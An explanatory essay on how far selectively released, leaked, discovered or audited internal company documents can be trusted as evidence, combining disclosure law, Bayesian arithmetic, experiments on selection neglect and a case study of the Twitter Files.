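# How reliable selectively disclosed internal documents are as evidence about technology companies

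## The four routes by which company documents reach outsiders

Internal documents are records a company makes for its own use, such as emails, test results, customer research, board slides, and drafts of these. Outsiders rarely see more than a small fraction of them, and somebody has chosen which ones. They learn what the documents contain when a company publishes one of its studies, an employee gives files to a newspaper, a lawsuit forces the company to disclose its files on one product, or an auditor examines the files and reports on them. Journalists, judges, legislators and investors then draw conclusions about the whole from that part, and those conclusions are sometimes correct.

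Governments increasingly rely on evidence that companies disclose about themselves. The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, requires the largest platforms and search engines to publish yearly reports on the risks they create and on audits of their compliance. In 2025, California applied a similar idea to the developers of the most powerful AI models with a law called SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the bargain behind it: the companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check. New York and Illinois have since passed comparable laws. All three states impose their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

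### Curated releases, leaks, discovery and audits

A *curated release* is internal material that the company or its owner selects and publishes. A *leak* is internal material that an insider passes to outsiders without the company's permission. *Discovery* is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents to the other. In an *audit*, an outside party examines a company against set criteria, either on a regulator's order or with the company's agreement.

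| | Curated release | Leak | Discovery | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the documents | The company | The company; the insider has copies of some | The company, then the opposing lawyers too | The company; the auditor reads them, sometimes only on site |
| Who selects | The company | The insider, then the journalists | Opposing lawyers ask, company lawyers search, both choose exhibits | The auditor, within criteria fixed beforehand |
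| Who may remove passages | The company | The insider and the newsroom | The company, for legal privilege or confidentiality; a judge settles disputes | The company, from the public version, on grounds set by law |
| Penalty for a false or incomplete account | Often none specific to the release; fines under the newer AI laws | Libel suits for a false story; the insider risks dismissal even for a true one | Court sanctions, up to losing the case | Fines for the company if it skips the audit or, in the EU, redacts without good reason |
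| Who can contradict it | Insiders, regulators, evaluators with private access | The company, which has the rest of the file | The other side, with the same documents in hand | Regulators; the company, in its own reply |

In a curated release, the company fills the first three roles itself, and the law regulates what it publishes more than what it withholds. Under section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code, the core of SB 53, a large AI developer must publish its own safety framework and a report on each new model. It may cut passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law, but it must describe the kind of cut and the reason for it, and keep the full text for five years. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.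 The developer can therefore keep an unflattering study private if the framework does not call for it and omitting it does not make the published account materially misleading.

According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments lowered the bill's maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any developer above the bill's revenue threshold. The amendments also took risk assessments of models in internal use out of public view, and the state's Office of Emergency Services receives confidential summaries instead.

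With a leak, an insider chooses the documents, but only from those their job let them open, and reporters then choose again from what they receive. An engineer on one team may copy that team's worries and never see another team's answer to them. The insider also takes a personal risk, which new laws reduce only in part. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, shields employees whose work concerns serious safety incidents when they report a danger to state or federal authorities, or to a manager or colleague with power to act, but not when they report it to newspapers. California's legislators dropped contractors from SB 53's protections, and Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards critics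 had wanted. The people who still go to the press are probably few and strongly motivated. The company can answer them by publishing more of the file, but that answer is a curated release.

In discovery, both sides in a lawsuit select documents. The opposing lawyers ask for everything on a subject. The company's lawyers run the search and hand over what they find, except confidential legal advice. Each side then shows the court the pages that help it. Concealment is risky because, under Rule 37 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge who finds that a company deliberately destroyed electronic files can tell the jury to presume that the files were unfavorable to the company, or can decide the case against it.

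Even the largest archives are incomplete. Lawsuits against the tobacco industry put more than 47 million pages into public collections, but *Tobacco industry issues management organizations*, which draws on them, says its account probably understates what happened because the companies had a history of destroying documents. Cigarette makers also withheld drafts of presentations as privileged or confidential, which limited the research in *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration*. The collections leave out companies that nobody sued, as *Transnational Tobacco Company Interests in Smokeless Tobacco in Europe* points out. *"Efforts to Reprioritise the Agenda" in China*, a study of British American Tobacco, had access to few files from the firm's Chinese subsidiary because the subsidiary had not been a defendant.

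Auditors may read more company documents than any other outsider, and they read them to answer fixed questions. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) reports that the EU's platforms hire their own independent auditors at least once a year. Illinois will be the first US state to require the same of large AI developers, starting in 2028. Under the Illinois act, the developer pays the auditor, but neither may hold a financial interest in the other and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted versions of the documents the developer has published under the act, though the developer may forbid note-taking or require the auditor to read them on its premises.

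The Illinois auditor judges compliance with the act, much of which consists of following a safety framework that the developer wrote. A clean report is therefore good evidence that the developer followed the framework but weak evidence that the framework was adequate. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that from January 2029 only people on a state register may audit AI companies' compliance with California law.

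Companies usually redact audits before the public reads them, and the rules for redaction differ by jurisdiction. The European Commission allows platforms to remove text only in exceptional cases, to protect confidential information, the security of the service, public security or users. Platforms must leave each cut visible and justify it to regulators, who receive the full report. The Commission objects to "silent redactions" because readers cannot tell that anything is missing, and it may treat unjustified cuts as a breach of the law. In Illinois, the copy that the developer must send to the state is the redacted one. Regulators can also be too secretive. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU bodies, found maladministration when the Commission withheld a platform's risk assessment under a general presumption of secrecy, and recommended that the Commission assess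 the document individually.

### Authentic, representative, correctly read

*An Introduction to Documentary Research*, a guide from the American Educational Research Association, lists four long-standing tests for archival material, set out by the sociologist John Scott: authenticity, credibility, representativeness and meaning. For company documents, they reduce to three questions.

1. Is the document *authentic*: is it what its presenter claims, with nothing altered?
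2. Is it *representative*: do the documents on show give a fair picture of all the relevant documents that exist?
3. Has the public *read it correctly*? Scott's tests of credibility and meaning both belong here, because someone who takes a genuine but mistaken memo for fact has misread it.

Scott doubted that a researcher could ever fully confirm a document's good qualities, and asked instead whether anyone could show that it lacked them. This approach suits company documents because an outsider with a few pages can sometimes prove that the selection is skewed, but can hardly ever prove that it is fair.

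An invented case shows how a genuine document can mislead. A company makes an electronic door lock. On March 3 an engineer writes a memo marked "draft". Two of 24 locks jammed in a cold chamber, so the engineer estimates that about one in twelve will fail in a hard winter and recommends delaying the launch. In April colleagues discover that the chamber was fifteen degrees too cold. They repeat the test with 600 locks, and three jam. A second memo replaces the first, with a failure rate of one in 200 and a recommendation to go ahead. The locks go on sale in June. That autumn somebody sends the March memo to a newspaper, which reports that the company knew one lock in twelve would fail.

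The memo is authentic but unrepresentative, since a larger and better test exists. The newspaper has also misread it, reporting one engineer's provisional estimate as something the company knew. The other routes would have produced different accounts. In a press release, the company would quote the April memo and leave out the March one. Discovery would probably bring out both, along with the emails sent between them. An auditor might record only that the company tests its locks before launch, as its procedures require.

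Those emails matter more than either memo. If they show that the chamber was at the right temperature in March, and that a manager chose a milder setting for the repeat because the launch date was close, then the draft was the better estimate and the final memo is misleading. Companies often respond to a leak by pointing out that a later version replaced the document. That is relevant, but readers also need to know why the company replaced it.

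### "Cherry-picked" and "out of context"

Companies that dislike a story about their documents tend to use one or both of these phrases. They are separate complaints, and each needs its own evidence.

Calling a set of documents "cherry-picked" means claiming that whoever chose them passed over others of the same kind that point the other way, so the set is untypical. One memo that favors the company shows only that the record is mixed. Proving the claim requires the whole comparable set (every cold test of a lock, say, or every survey on the same subject), or a count of that set by someone neither party controls. Because the phrase also implies bad faith, the company has to show that the selector had the other documents. A leaker who left the company in March and never saw a memo written in April has supplied a skewed sample without cherry-picking it.

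Someone who complains that a passage was taken "out of context" is claiming that the surrounding text, or a document the passage responds to, changes its meaning. Capra and Richter (2020) give a clear example from American evidence law. A defendant tells the police that he bought the gun but sold it months before the murder, and the prosecution presents only the admission that he bought it. Every word the jury hears is genuine. Proving the complaint means producing the missing words and showing what they change, which is usually much less work than opening a whole archive.

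When one party in an American court presents an extract from a document, Rule 106 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets the opposing party insist that the jury hear, at the same time, whatever else it ought in fairness to consider. The rule's latest amendments appear in Carolina Academic Press' *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* (2023). The drafters explained in their original note, which Casemine reprints, that an extract can mislead and that correcting the impression later in the trial does not work well. Newspaper readers have no such protection, and they may see a company's fuller version days after the headline or never.

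Lawyers disagree about how much surrounding material counts as context. *Two Rules of Completeness* (Bouck, 2024) describes a broad reading, which lets a party add any relevant statement that gives the jury context, and a narrow one, which lets a party add only as much as the jury needs to understand the first statement. The narrow reading is more useful for judging press stories. On the broad one, "context" can include anything the company would like people to know, so a complaint about missing context can no longer be tested. If the newspaper had cropped the word "draft" from the lock memo, the company could fairly say that the memo had been quoted out of context. The newspaper's failure to mention the April test is a problem of selection instead.

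In both cases the company normally holds the material that would settle the argument, and the complaint remains an unproven assertion until somebody produces it. The company may have decent reasons to withhold the material, such as customers' privacy or a pending lawsuit, and how much its silence should count against it is a question of probability.

### Upheld, revised, rejected or unresolved

Some public claims about company documents can be scored later, when fuller evidence comes out. A claim is *upheld* if that evidence supports it as stated, *revised* if the core survives but its size, scope or certainty changes, and *rejected* if the evidence contradicts the core. It is *unresolved* if no fuller evidence has come out or if the fuller evidence conflicts.

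Fuller evidence is material that goes beyond the first disclosure and that whoever selected that disclosure did not control, such as the complete study behind a leaked slide, a trial record with both sides' exhibits, or the findings of a regulator who read the unredacted file. A company's denial does not qualify, nor does a settlement in which it admits nothing, or years without an objection. The same test applies to claims companies make in their own favor and to claims against them.

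Each verdict applies to a specific claim as worded, so one document can receive several. The lock memo in the first version of the story receives four, now that both test reports are public. "An engineer advised delaying the launch" is upheld. "The locks jam in the cold" is revised to a rate of about one in 200. "The company knew one in twelve would fail" is rejected. "Managers pressed the engineers to change their advice" is unresolved until the emails come out.

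Counting such verdicts does not show how often leaks or press releases are accurate. Fuller evidence tends to emerge when somebody sues, investigates or keeps digging, and people seldom do that over a document that worried no one. The documents that can be judged are therefore the contested ones, and most company documents, accurate or not, never get a verdict.

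## What selected evidence can and cannot prove

A company that answers a damaging story with silence, or with three flattering charts, has still given readers some evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, puts a number on how much. The rule is simplest in odds. A reader who thinks a product three times as likely to be safe as unsafe holds odds of 3 to 1 on safety, which is a probability of 75 percent. After new evidence:

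new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds of the claim unchanged. A ratio of 10 turns odds of 3 to 1 into 30 to 1, a probability of about 97 percent.

When someone shows a reader a selected document, the reader knows both that the files contained such a document and that the person chose it. The usual mistake is to work out the probability of something other than this combined event. If the person would have chosen the document whenever it was there, the reader should ask how often a safe company and an unsafe one would have a document like it somewhere in their files.

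### Three results out of ten

Suppose a company has run ten independent tests on a product. Each test passes with probability 0.9 if the product is safe and 0.5 if it is not, and a reader starts with even odds that it is safe. The company publishes three results, all passes.

When a company runs ten tests on a product and publishes three passes, the strength of that evidence depends on how it chose them. In this example, the tests are independent, a safe product passes each one 90 percent of the time, an unsafe product passes 50 percent of the time, and the reader initially considers the two equally likely. If the company had picked the three tests at random, three passes would be 5.8 times as likely from a safe product as from an unsafe one, and the reader should be 85 percent confident that the product is safe. But if the company would publish three passes whenever it had them, the reader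 learns only that the product passed at least three of the ten tests. A safe product almost always does. An unsafe product does 94.5 percent of the time, because only 56 of the 1,024 equally likely sets of results contain fewer than three passes. The ratio is therefore about 1.06, and the reader should be only 51 percent confident that the product is safe.

A critic with access to the same ten tests shows the reader three failures. Each failure is five times as likely from an unsafe product as from a safe one (0.5 against 0.1), so a reader who ignores how the failures were selected gets a likelihood ratio of 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 and becomes 99 percent sure that the product is unsafe. But the critic could also choose which results to show. An unsafe product fails at least three of the ten tests 94.5 percent of the time, and a safe one does so only 7 percent of the time. Accounting for the critic's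 choice lowers the ratio to 13.5, which still leaves the reader 93 percent sure.

| What the reader sees | Probability if safe | Probability if unsafe | Likelihood ratio | Conclusion from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three passes, drawn by lot | 0.729 | 0.125 | 5.8 for safe | 85% safe |
| Three passes, chosen from 10 tests | almost 1 | 0.945 | 1.06 for safe | 51% safe |
| Three failures, drawn by lot | 0.001 | 0.125 | 125 for unsafe | 99% unsafe |
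| Three failures, chosen from 10 tests | 0.070 | 0.945 | 13.5 for unsafe | 93% unsafe |
| Three failures, chosen from 100 tests | 0.998 | almost 1 | 1.002 for unsafe | 50% unsafe |

Readers often do not know whether a critic selected the evidence. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the critic picked the three failures and that the critic came across three tests at random. The ratio is then about 15, far closer to the 13.5 for picked failures than to the 125 for a random sample. People who look for failures find them much more often than people who come across tests at random, so three failures are themselves a sign that somebody went looking. A modest suspicion of selection therefore removes most of the extra weight that a random sample would have carried.

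The critic's motives can instead strengthen the evidence. The figure of 13.5 assumes that the critic would publish the three failures whether or not the product was safe. But an insider may know more than those three results, and may be willing to risk a job only over a real danger. If the insider would speak out 60 percent of the time when the product is unsafe and 20 percent of the time when it is safe, the ratio triples to about 40. A reader needs some reason to use the higher ratio, because a rival or an employee with a grudge would probably publish the failures even if the product were safe.

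### Damaging documents and large archives

Selection removed nearly all the value of the company's three passes as evidence, but the critic's three failures kept most of theirs. Even an unsafe product passes half its tests, so safe and unsafe companies both have passes to show, while few safe companies have three failures in ten tests. A damaging document usually deserves more weight than a flattering one, even when a hostile person picked it, because every company has flattering documents and an innocent company would rarely have the damaging one.

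Bad news is not always stronger evidence than good news. If the company publishes nine passes out of ten tests, the evidence favors a safe product by about 69 to 1, because an unsafe product would pass nine or more only about 1 percent of the time. Seven passes chosen by the company are about as strong evidence as three picked at random. Even careful companies' engineers write worried emails and pessimistic drafts as part of the job, so a worried email does little to distinguish a careful company from a reckless one.

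The size of the archive matters as much as the content of the document. If the company has run 100 tests, a safe product will fail about ten of them, and a critic will be able to find at least three failures 99.8 percent of the time, so showing three is almost no evidence that the product is unsafe. The critic would have to show about 15 failures to regain the ratio of 13.5, and 20 would raise it to roughly 500. When the archive is large, a count of the failures is therefore more useful to a reader than examples.

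The same arithmetic applies to pages of email. Suppose that one page in a million at an innocent company reads like an admission of guilt, because of a bad joke or careless phrase, and that a guilty company always has at least one such page. In a file of 10,000 pages, an innocent company has about a 1 percent chance of having one, so finding one is about 100 times as likely at a guilty company. In a file of a million pages, the innocent company's chance is 63 percent, and finding one is only 1.6 times as likely at a guilty company. The public tobacco collections are more than 40 times as large as that, so a single careless sentence from them would mean little. The stronger evidence in them is documents that innocent companies do not produce by accident, such as a plan with a budget and signatures, and patterns that repeat across years.

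These calculations treat each test as independent, but real documents seldom are. If the same faulty instrument produced all three failures, they provide little more evidence than one would. Similarly, if colleagues forward one engineer's estimate in five memos, the memos together provide only one estimate.

Outsiders also rarely know how many comparable documents exist. Drug trials are an exception. Regulators' files include trials that companies never published, so researchers could measure the selection directly. Elsewhere, the practical remedy is to keep interested parties from choosing the evidence. A regulator who picks three of the ten tests at random can use the simple ratios of 5.8 and 125, and therefore learns more from those three results than from six that the company picked.

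### When silence is bad news

The strength of this evidence depends on what the reader assumes about the unpublished tests. The ratio of 1.06 is based on the assumption that the company published three passes because it had room for only three. If the company instead published every pass it had, the product failed the other seven tests, and the odds are about 13,000 to 1 that it is unsafe.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives a reason to assume the worst about what is withheld. In its example, a seller knows how many apples are in a box, while buyers know only that it holds at most 100. The seller can be vague but can't lie, because buyers can count the apples later. If the seller promises "at least six", buyers can conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged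 more. By the same reasoning, a seller who promises nothing must have an empty box.

The argument can also start from the fullest box. A seller with 100 apples gains by announcing it. Buyers then know that a silent seller has at most 99, so the seller with 99 announces that too, and so on until only the empty box is left. Economists call this *unraveling*. By Grossman's reasoning, even a monopolist who will never meet the same customers again discloses everything, because it would earn less by staying silent.

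Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who may hide any of his several pieces of data but not alter them. Buyers assume that anything he hides is bad, so he hides nothing. Milgrom also worked out a version closer to a press release, in which buyers can take in only a few pieces. The salesman shows the best few, and buyers assume that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. In the example of the ten tests, where every result is a pass or a fail and the company has room for three, this reasoning leads back to 1.06, so the company's selection does not mislead buyers.

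The result depends on strong conditions. In Milgrom's main model, buyers can check the salesman's statement "I have reported everything I know" as well as each piece of data. Milgrom left open the case in which buyers cannot tell how much data the salesman has. The accounting scholar Ronald Dye took up that case in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). In his model, only some managers have news and investors cannot tell which ones, so a manager with bad news can pass for one who has no news.

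A hypothetical example shows how much companies can hide when readers don't know which of them have results. A safety test gives scores from 0 to 100, all equally likely, and 75 percent of companies have run it. Readers can check a published score, but they cannot tell whether a silent company has one. Companies end up publishing scores above about 33 and withholding lower ones. Half the silent companies never ran the test and would average 50, while the other half are hiding scores that average about 17. The fair estimate for a silent company is therefore about 33, so only companies that scored higher gain by publishing.

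Silence in this case is bad news, since 33 is well below 50, but 33 is still far above the zero that unraveling predicts. If 99 percent of companies have run the test, the cutoff falls to 9. If only half have, it rises to 41. A rule that made companies list the tests they had run, even without the results, would prevent most companies with bad scores from passing as companies that never ran the test. Without such a rule, a company that expects a bad score may also prefer not to run the test.

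Companies can also have legitimate reasons not to publish, such as customers' privacy, trade secrets or a pending lawsuit. A company with decent but unremarkable results may reasonably keep them private, and a reader who assumes the worst about it will be wrong. Inferring bad news from silence also requires an audience that agrees on what good news is. A finding that a feature keeps people online longer may please investors and alarm regulators, so a company that withholds it could be hiding it from either.

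Adding a second informant with opposite interests does not always correct for selective disclosure, and it can leave the reader worse off. In some of the models in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019), informants face a penalty for hiding information, and each reveals more when the other does. Where the penalty is for publishing verifiable information, each reveals less when the other reveals more, and the reader can end up knowing less than with one informant. Courts that punish the destruction of files come closer to the first case, while voluntary publication, with its legal and commercial risks, comes closer to the second.

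Unraveling also fails if readers do not assume that withheld information is bad. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game where a sender with private information decided whether to disclose it, and a receiver then acted on what the sender had or had not disclosed. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not skeptical enough about withheld information, which made it sensible for senders to withhold bad news.

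### How people judge one-sided evidence

Readers of a leak or a press release see only some of the evidence and must allow for what was left out. *Selection neglect* is the tendency to judge the available evidence without making that allowance. Psychologists have found it even in people who were told plainly that some evidence was missing.

Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave 137 students short summaries of six legal cases. Some students read the arguments of both sides and voted as jurors. Others read the background and one side's arguments, or the background alone. All of them predicted how many of 20 jurors who had read both sides would favor the plaintiff. The average prediction was 12.3 among students who had read only the plaintiff's side, 11.3 among those who had read both sides, and 9.5 among those who had read only the defendant's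 side.

The experimenters repeatedly reminded students who saw only one side that the jurors had seen more. These students could also have guessed most of the missing arguments, because neither side's arguments added facts to the background summary. They were slightly more confident than students who had read both sides. When asked for a range that would contain the true vote 90 percent of the time, they gave ranges about 10.4 votes wide, compared with 11.1 for students who had read both sides. Their predictions were on the whole no more accurate, and those of students who saw only the plaintiff's side were less accurate. The bias was largest in evenly balanced cases, where both sides had persuasive arguments.

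A longer presentation made the bias stronger. When 203 other students watched actors deliver lawyers' speeches of nearly four minutes, the gap between those who heard only the plaintiff's side and those who heard only the defendant's grew to almost five votes.

In a final experiment, 149 students read one side of each of two cases. Some of them rated whether the other side's arguments were likely to be weaker or stronger before making their prediction. The gap in that group was 2.7 votes, compared with 7.1 among students who went straight to the prediction. Students who answered the question rated the unseen arguments as only slightly weaker than the ones they had read, so those who weren't asked had mostly failed to think about the other side rather than dismissed it.

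Those students were guessing at opinions, and the missing arguments had no exact value. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) used a task with a correct answer. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants were paid up to €18 to estimate their average. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed every further number that agreed with the guess. It added others only if needed to make up three, and hid the rest. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

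In one round, a participant who followed the first number saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. The two hidden numbers had to be below 100, where the average is 70, so the best estimate of the average of all six was 110. A control group of 38 people saw the same four numbers plus two 70s in place of the hidden ones, and their median answer was 110. The 74 people who had to work out the missing numbers gave a median answer of 120, halfway between 110 and the visible numbers' average of 130.

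Over all eight rounds, the group with hidden numbers scored 0.4 to 0.6 higher than the control group on a scale where 0 is the correct inference and 1 is simply averaging the visible numbers. Among participants who followed a consistent rule, 87 percent either corrected fully for the hidden numbers or did not correct at all. People arguing publicly about a leaked document may divide in the same way, with some allowing for what they have not seen and others never considering it.

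Arithmetic was not the main obstacle, since almost 80 percent of participants gave the right answer when Enke asked directly for the average of numbers drawn only from above, or only from below, 100. A one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers the computer had not shown lowered the average neglect score from 0.50 to 0.30 and the median from 0.50 to 0.10. Harder sums increased neglect even when the hidden numbers were just as easy to infer, apparently because participants had less attention left for them. This suggests that readers of company documents are more likely to forget about missing pages when the material is long and technical.

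Enke's results held up in a new group of 75 people and in an earlier set of experiments with 15 draws instead of six. In the earlier set, participants saw the answers of two others who had received the same information, and most kept their own answer even when the others disagreed. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, found strong selection neglect in an investment game in which people learn from the results of others. The bias was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated, presumably because skilled investors reject more bad projects, which makes the results that others see more flattering. Readers would face the same difficulty with a company that has a skilled communications department.

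### Journalists, judges and regulators

None of these experiments tested people who handle company documents professionally. Brenner and colleagues recruited students for course credit and asked them to predict other students' votes. Enke's participants worked alone with a computer that had no motive to mislead them. Journalists have editors and lawyers, their reputations depend on their stories, and they can call the company and ask for the other memos. The bias in the experiments came from hearing only one side, and a judge normally hears the opposing side too, so the results probably exaggerate the danger in a courtroom.

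In other respects, the laboratory task was easier than judging evidence in real life. Enke's participants knew how many numbers the computer had drawn and the rule it used to hide some of them. Enke expects selection to be much harder to correct for in real settings. A reporter with a folder of leaked emails doesn't know how many other emails exist or how the source chose these.

Experience may not teach people to allow for missing evidence. Jin and colleagues found that receivers were too trusting only when they lacked repeated feedback, which suggests that practice helps. Yet in Enke's study, participants who learned the right answers to six practice rounds did no better afterward. Professionals get less feedback than either group, because fuller evidence about a company document seldom comes out and may take years when it does.

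The experiments also did not reproduce the hostility that many people already feel toward a particular company. A reader who distrusts the company may overcorrect by treating every document it publishes as worthless, while accepting every document from its critics at face value. Selection neglect would explain only the reader's trust in the critics' documents.

One research team prompted people to consider how strong the missing side was likely to be, and the other prompted them to think about the items nobody had shown. Both prompts worked and are short enough for any newsroom or agency to copy, but neither team tested its prompt on working professionals.

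## Documents the company or its owner chooses to release

Companies usually publish internal files to make themselves look good, but Elon Musk released Twitter's to discredit its previous management. He bought the company in October 2022, and that December he gave a small group of journalists access to its archive of emails and chat messages. In the Twitter Files, a series of threads posted on the site between December 2022 and March 2023, they accused the old management of secretly suppressing conservative users and policing speech on the government's behalf.

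### Access to Twitter's archive

Musk picked the journalists himself. Matt Taibbi, a magazine writer, posted the first thread on December 2. That evening Musk texted Bari Weiss, the founder of The Free Press, to ask how soon she could get to headquarters, as Weiss (2022) recounts in *Our Reporting at Twitter*. According to Fox News, Musk's only condition was that the findings appear on Twitter first. Weiss's team worked through lawyers and searched for names and dates with e-discovery software, which law firms use to search files in lawsuits. Weiss denied picking documents to suit an agenda. She may be sincere, but searching for names and dates finds messages about people and events the searcher already considers interesting, and doesn't reveal how typical those messages are.

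Other people also affected which documents were released. Jim Baker, Twitter's deputy general counsel and a former general counsel of the FBI, vetted the first batch without Musk's knowledge, and Musk fired him. Weiss fell out with Musk in mid-December, and Fox News reported that she no longer had the same access afterward, though she would not describe it as revoked.

Some people who appeared in the Files could compare them with their own memories. In *Interpreting the 'Twitter Files'*, Linvill and Warren (2023) discuss a January thread that presented their small research lab at Clemson University as one of the outsiders pressing Twitter to blame accounts on Russia. They say the thread showed one side of part of an exchange that had lasted years. Twitter had already suspended every account they had identified to it, and its executives were annoyed that the researchers had taken their conclusions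 to the press. Linvill and Warren also point to several messages in the Files in which Twitter rejected outside advice.

### What the Files revealed

In October 2020, three weeks before the presidential election, the New York Post published emails that it said came from a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter. Twitter stopped users from sharing the link, citing its rule against hacked material. Taibbi's first thread covered that decision. David Ingram, an NBC reporter interviewed by Hendrix (2022) in *Scrutinizing "The Twitter Files"*, thought most of the facts in the thread were already public and the new material was the argument inside the company. Twitter's chief lawyer defended the block, communications staff warned it was hard to justify, and a Democratic congressman wrote to complain. The internal emails contained very little about wanting to help either candidate. Yoel Roth,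 Twitter's former head of trust and safety, had already said in an interview that he disagreed with the block at the time.

Later threads contained more new information. Weiss showed that Twitter had quietly limited the reach of some prominent conservatives and of Jay Bhattacharya, a Stanford professor who opposed Covid lockdowns. Staff had also punished the account Libs of TikTok several times while admitting internally that it had never broken the rule on hateful conduct. Twitter banned Donald Trump on January 8, 2021, although several of the employees who enforced its rules did not think his tweets of January 6 had broken them. The eighth instalment, by Lee Fang of the Intercept, impressed even the technology blog Techdirt, one of the project's harshest critics, which headlined its response *Finally! An Interesting Twitter Files That Appears To Reveal Sketchy Government Behavior*.

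The free-speech organization FIRE published the best case for the release, *The 'Twitter Files' have opened the company's censorship decisions to public scrutiny*. In it, Robert Shibley, a senior fellow giving his own opinion, argues that hidden limits on reach are worse than open bans because neither the speaker nor the audience knows about them, and that they let a company pass off its preferences as public opinion. Shibley notes that Twitter banned Trump but left up a tweet in which Ethiopia's prime minister called on people to take up arms. He is suspicious of a message in which Roth wrote that he had run out of generic calendar names for his meetings with government agencies. FIRE separately reported that the FBI had asked Twitter for the locations of users it suspected of spreading false election information.

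Shibley's central point is hard to dispute. Whatever Musk's motives, the public learned true things that the old management would never have published. But the claim of political bias needs more evidence than examples, and Weiss's thread named only a handful of accounts. Musk could have tested the claim by ordering a count of every account whose reach Twitter had limited, sorted by political leaning.

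### The 22 million tweets

On March 9, 2023, just before testifying to a House subcommittee, Taibbi wrote that the Election Integrity Partnership had "succeeded in getting nearly 22 million tweets labeled" before the 2020 election. He attributed the number to the partnership's own data. The partnership, a group of researchers from Stanford, the University of Washington and two other organizations, tracked election rumors.

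As Techdirt pointed out, the partnership's 2021 report explains the number. The researchers collected 21,897,364 tweets to study how rumors had spread, 14.9 million of them through keyword searches. They had identified only 2,890 tweets as breaking Twitter's rules, according to a letter from House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2023) asking Taibbi to correct his testimony. Across all platforms, companies labeled 21 percent of the links the partnership reported, removed 13 percent and took no action on 65 percent. The report gives no separate rate for Twitter, but at the average rate Twitter would have acted on about 1,000 tweets.

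Taibbi got the 22 million figure from Mike Benz, who had spent about two months at the State Department, not from Twitter's archive. DiResta's *When Matt Taibbi Met Mike Benz* includes a recording of an online discussion, held a week before the testimony, in which Benz told Taibbi that the partnership had "censored 22 million tweets". DiResta worked on the partnership and Benz had accused her by name, so she is not a neutral witness, but anyone can check the recording and the 2021 report. By putting the figure in a Twitter Files thread, Taibbi gave an outsider's claim the authority of internal documents.

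The partnership's defenders also made a false claim. Stanford said the group did not recommend any action to platforms, and the House Democrats repeated this in their letter. The group's messages later came out through a long legal fight, and Taibbi (2025) quotes several in *How I Almost Went to the Clink Over One Letter*, including "We recommend Twitter remove the tweet as it is a fairly clear violation."

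### CIS and CISA

In the same thread, Taibbi quoted a Twitter message as "According to CIS[A], escalated via EIP". The original said CIS, the Center for Internet Security, which is a private nonprofit. Adding the "A" changed it to CISA, the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, so the message appeared to show the government reporting tweets. Mehdi Hasan of MSNBC pointed out the mistake in an interview on April 6, 2023, and Taibbi admitted it and deleted the tweet. According to the 2021 report, CIS supplied 16 percent of the reports and the four research groups supplied 79 percent.

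The House Democrats also found that Taibbi had posted an image of a federal grant to NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, with part of the date cropped out. The full record shows that the money arrived in September 2021, ten months after the election Taibbi was writing about.

By 2025 Taibbi regretted the admission. He called the extra letter an "alleged error" and quoted emails in which CISA and its parent department planned a central portal for reporting election misinformation. Fang argues in *MSNBC's Mehdi Hasan Gets Basic Facts Wrong on DHS Content Moderation Partnership* that CISA and the partnership did work together. The emails are good evidence that the agency wanted a reporting channel, but much weaker evidence that it told Twitter what to remove, as the altered quotation implied.

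The errors also damaged the reputation of unrelated material. The Nation wrote that nearly everyone outside the political right already thought the disclosures mattered little, and that the Hasan interview hardened this view. Taibbi's mistakes about the partnership have no bearing on whether Weiss was right about hidden limits on reach.

### The government and the New York Post

Taibbi wrote in the first thread that he had seen no evidence of government involvement in the decision to block the Post's story. Fox News later suggested that Baker might have held back relevant files. According to Reason, another Twitter Files author, Michael Shellenberger, then published documents suggesting that general warnings from the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security about foreign interference had made Twitter's staff too cautious. Those warnings came while Trump was president. Neither Taibbi nor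 Shellenberger produced an order to block the story.

Musk went further than the journalists. He shared a message in which Biden's 2020 campaign asked Twitter to review several tweets, and suggested that it proved a violation of the First Amendment, which restricts the government, not campaigns. *What's actually in the Twitter Files?* (Capitalisn't, 2023) notes that Taibbi had not disclosed what the tweets contained, and that web archives later supplied four of the five. Some contained nude images of Hunter Biden posted without his consent. Taibbi told Hasan that he had known this and had not needed to mention it. This is a proven case of quoting out of context, because the missing content changes the meaning of the request.

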